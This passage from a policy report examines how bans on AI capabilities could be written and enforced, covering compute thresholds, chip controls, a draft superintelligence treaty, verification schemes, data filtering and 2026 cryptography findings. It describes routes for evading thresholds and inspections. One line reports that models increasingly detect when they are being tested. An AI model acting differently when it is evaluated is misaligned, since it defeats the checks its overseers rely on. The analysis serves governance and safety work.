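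Making a protein that sticks to a target is normal drug research and far from making a weapon. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so a ban on specialist tools would have removed part of the method. But a law written for models trained mainly on biological data would not have covered the model that produced the designs. GPT-6 would probably have crossed the order's general threshold because of its size. A smaller general-purpose model that later learned the same skill might cross neither threshold.

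Definitions based on intended purpose have the same weakness. One EU member state suggested banning AI systems "intended to develop or distribute malware". The European Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough, but marked the idea for further monitoring. Such a ban would cover a program that criminals sell for writing viruses, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which can break into a hardened network, because OpenAI sells it for general use.

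If a law covers general-purpose models based on what they can do, the regulator has to decide what to forbid. Withdrawing a model over one ability among thousands would be politically very difficult if hundreds of millions of people use it. The likely compromise is the one in the EU's ban on sexual images, which lets the company keep the model on sale if its safeguards are good enough. The ban on a capability then becomes a duty to maintain safeguards, and its success depends on how hard those safeguards are to remove.

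### Training compute thresholds

A compute threshold avoids the problem of purpose by covering any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold only triggers these duties, but a legislature could use a similar one for a ban.

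The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token. It then does about twice as much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, therefore needs

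6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is below the EU's line, and the developer could increase the training text to almost 24 trillion tokens without crossing it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so its main training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

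The simplest way to avoid the threshold is to train a model just below it. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) summarises earlier research finding that distillation cuts training costs while preserving performance, so a developer can use it to stay further below the threshold. Another company can also take a finished open-weight model and train it further for a dangerous task, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

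Longer reasoning at the time of use also weakens the measure. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out more intermediate steps before it answers, and none of this counts as training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each of a billion questions, it would use 1.4 × 10^25 operations. This is more than twice the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train it, but the model's measured compute would stay at the training figure.

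*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. A threshold of 10^25 operations also spares most universities and companies, which don't have enough chips to reach it. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models to examine, then test those models to decide what to do about them.

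Lawmakers can also broaden what a computing threshold covers. The preamble of the EU's AI Act counts the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data before release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts later training by the developer. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered models distilled from a model above its threshold, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk, so a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations can't be sure of avoiding the rules for such models.

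These changes deal fairly well with later training by the same developer, and partly with distillation. They do little about extra reasoning when a model is used, or about an outsider who cheaply retrains an open-weight model. The law's threshold is based on compute, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, while lowering it will cover more harmless ones.

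### Forbidding the training run

All the rules above allow a company to train a dangerous model, and most allow it to keep one for its own use. A ban on the training run forbids both, which matters if the danger comes from theft, use inside the company, or an irreversible open-weight release. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for this kind of ban, since it objects to the development of superintelligence itself.

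An inspector would look at the developer's plans and the chips and electricity a data centre uses. A developer could stay within the law by dividing one large training run into several, each starting from the model the previous one produced. The law could add the stages together, as the American rule on renting chips adds together linked data centres. The developer could also move to a country without the ban, or carry out the most expensive stage there and bring the model home for further training, unless the law also covered imported models.

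More basically, no one can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The statement defines superintelligence by what it would be able to do, which inspectors can't measure before training. The ban would have to rely on a substitute such as a compute threshold, with its weaknesses, or on the developer's stated aim, which the developer can change. Inspectors could also stop a training run when tests show a worrying ability, but by then the developer would have a model with that ability.

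## Enforcing a ban on an AI capability

People have got around the facial recognition bans and the chip controls in seven main ways. They have used another organization's system, gone to a private supplier, redesigned a restricted product, smuggled it, used it remotely, hidden what they were doing, or had the rule loosened. All seven have a counterpart in AI. The evidence is thinner for AI models than for chips, mainly because few governments have banned an AI capability yet.

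A ban on an AI capability would be harder to enforce in one important respect, because anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can easily copy them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 1,000 H100 GPUs about six months. The finished weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so they fit on a memory stick and can be downloaded in about twenty minutes over a fast connection.

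Few companies can train a leading model, and the chips they need come from very few factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and estimates that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Inspectors could keep track of so few factories and researchers, but they would have to act before anyone outside the company obtained a model's weights.

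### Other bodies, suppliers and redesigned models

A company banned from using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption could ask a foreign laboratory to do it and send back the results, much as Austin's police emailed photographs to Leander. There seems to be no documented case of this yet. The remedy would resemble Berkeley's ban on both requesting a search and using its results. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids its members to fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research. That would cover a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third, but the treaty can't bind a country that doesn't join.

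Private suppliers already sell forbidden AI services. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the EU's ban took effect. Other suppliers restrict dangerous abilities voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. A ban could require every supplier to limit access in this way and to check who is behind each account, although a reseller with a clean record might still pass the checks.

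The best evidence on circumvention by redesign comes from Nvidia's chips. An AI developer could similarly train a model just below a legal threshold, or switch to a method that the law doesn't mention. Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty covering only machine learning, the approach behind today's models, would encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence. They would let the treaty's technical director change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. By comparison, the American government took more than a year to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip.

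The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This weakens any ban that depends on test results.

### Smuggling, remote use, concealment and repeal

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. To smuggle a model, a thief only has to copy its weights, which can cross a border without customs officers seeing them, so the main defence is the developer's own security. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption, though this fear is not evidence of a theft. A thief would need many chips to offer a stolen model to millions of people, but far fewer to use it for one attack.

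Remote use is the best-documented way around chip export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, have trained models in data centres outside China. Checking a chip's location doesn't detect this, so inspectors would have to find out who is using the chip and for what.

Violations are easier to conceal when the ban covers a capability inside a company. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption. If they had kept quiet, outsiders would have had no obvious way to find out. Employees would have known, however, and the draft treaty is meant to make it safe for them to talk. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and it offers them and their families asylum.

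Governments have also dropped AI rules before anyone had much chance to break them. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule without ever enforcing it. A legislature can make this less likely by agreeing in advance on the conditions for lifting a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, lifting a ban only after researchers have a years-long record of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They would also let the treaty's council cap chip production, so that a country that left wouldn't already have a large stockpile of chips.

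### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. A regulator can make a website take the model down, but anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft treaty does not prohibit people from using these models, because its drafters consider stopping them infeasible. It prohibits only extensive further training.

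A ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models has to work before the release. The regulator would need to test each model, with its refusals trained away, while the developer still had the only copy. Approving a dangerous model by mistake could not be undone, which matters most for harms that a single successful attempt could cause.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned the relevant facts. Further training can undo the refusals, and the model still contains the facts. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried instead to prevent a model from learning the facts.

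Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from some of the training data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text, to select which of these to remove. The filtered models performed much worse on the topics used as a stand-in for dangerous biology but showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

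The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, and filtering outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

That is a good result for an open-weight model, but the attack was small. The usual formula for training compute gives

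6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

which a single H100 could do in about nine hours. A government or a well-funded group could train for much longer. It might have more trouble finding enough useful text than finding the chip, since much of the most dangerous knowledge is presumably not on public websites.

A bigger limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. A person who connects a filtered model to a search engine, or pastes in a few scientific papers, can get back some of the help that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

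It is also uncertain how well the method would work for the largest models. DeepSeek's V3 has almost a hundred times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may be able to infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data with little effect on an ordinary chatbot, but writing good software takes much of the same knowledge as hacking.

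A law could still require developers to filter a model's training data before they publish its weights. Inspectors could check this by searching the data, which is a better-defined task than predicting what strangers will do with the model. But they would need access to all of the data, and the rule would not affect models already in circulation.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their treaty would do this by limiting training and making countries account for their chips.

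| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training above 10^22 operations but within these limits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a registered and monitored facility |

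These limits are strict. The main training of DeepSeek's V3 was more than three times the highest limit, and the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is ten times that limit. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into registered facilities and list every chip in them, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, whereas Nvidia now loses track of its chips after two or three sales.

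Inside the data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and re-run some of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require operators to install slow connections between chips, which would let the chips run existing models but make large training runs impractical. Nvidia's A800 was based on the same idea, but its connections were not slow enough to have much effect.

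The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape registration would be of little use for forbidden training. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24, the treaty's main limit, in twelve days, and inspectors might miss it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. A single violation of that limit wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters deliberately set it below the level they consider dangerous.

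Better training methods would make small clusters more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips can do that many in a week. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could make progress on a new method without attracting attention.

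The treaty allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. During those 24 hours, inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But each inspection needs the unanimous approval of the treaty's council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The two governments would still have their own spies and satellites, but the veto makes the treaty harder to enforce against the two countries most able to break it.

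One objection to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is that tracking researchers and centralising chips would help authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power, which would be worse. This reply is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Another objection is that the treaty is too lenient, because a country that kept its chips could leave and quickly resume training. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would give other countries more time to react, but doubt that this would be worth losing the chips' beneficial uses. They also admit that no government currently has the political will to sign.

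The treaty would do much less against a narrower danger, such as an existing model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because it lets people keep running the models they have. Retraining a small model on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack would also take only about 1/800 of the computation that requires approval.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on finding out what large data centres do with their chips. Governments could use the paper's scheme to check one another's compliance with various rules, including a rule that developers must evaluate a model's risks before releasing it widely. One of the scheme's six layers relies on security features inside the chips, two rely on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

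A chip could produce a signed certificate of the program it ran. A network tap could record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, and a sensor could measure their electricity use to estimate how much computing they had done. If the certificates accounted for only half of the electricity, the operator would have to explain the rest.

Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The operator would store a record of each job, and the inspectors would pick some pieces at random, run them again on a computer they trusted and compare the results. They wouldn't need to repeat much. If 2 percent of the pieces contained forbidden work, a check of 100 random pieces would find at least one of them with a probability of

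1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A check of 200 would raise this to 98 percent. The method works only if rerunning the work gives the same answer, which is hard to ensure because chips round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. It also covers only the work that the operator recorded, so inspectors need the taps and sensors to detect unrecorded work.

Having six layers means a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each layer missed half of all violations, and the failures were independent, only 1.6 percent of violations would get past all six. In practice, the failures wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with the sensors and threaten the whistleblowers at the same time.

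The scheme is meant for sites with thousands of advanced chips, so it would miss someone retraining an open-weight model on a few. It also can't monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. Scher and colleagues say technical checks in general have this problem, and add that the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the software. They expect current chips to have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and want inspectors on site until the technology improves, which could take two to five years.

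Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices don't exist yet or still need thorough testing. They also want protections against abuse. Equipment that can detect a forbidden training run could reveal a company's trade secrets or a government's military work, and whoever controlled the inspections would have a lot of power over everyone else's AI.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

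Several leading American companies already restrict one specific AI capability, finding weaknesses in encryption, and they introduced these restrictions quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

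The later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

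The statement did not announce a pause in research. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The article is a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. VandeHei also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

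Reuters reports that the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, demanding to see important findings first, and limiting what customers can do with AI models in this area. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

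This case shows the advantage of having few companies to deal with. The NSA could reach the leading American developers without inspecting any data centres, and the developers had voluntarily told the government about their progress. The process might have gone less smoothly if one of them had wanted to sell the findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser adds that if American companies stop looking for such discoveries, their adversaries can make similar ones, and the people who protect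 computer systems will learn about the weaknesses later. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their statement. Their restrictions on publishing are consistent with her view, but a pause in the research is not. Her argument is strong over several years, because a mathematical result is even easier to copy than a model's weights, and another laboratory can find it independently. It is weaker over a few months, when only a handful of companies may have models good enough to repeat the work. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, which most people don't have.

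A few months could be valuable because newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses before the two companies finish replacing their encryption, and many other organisations will probably take longer.
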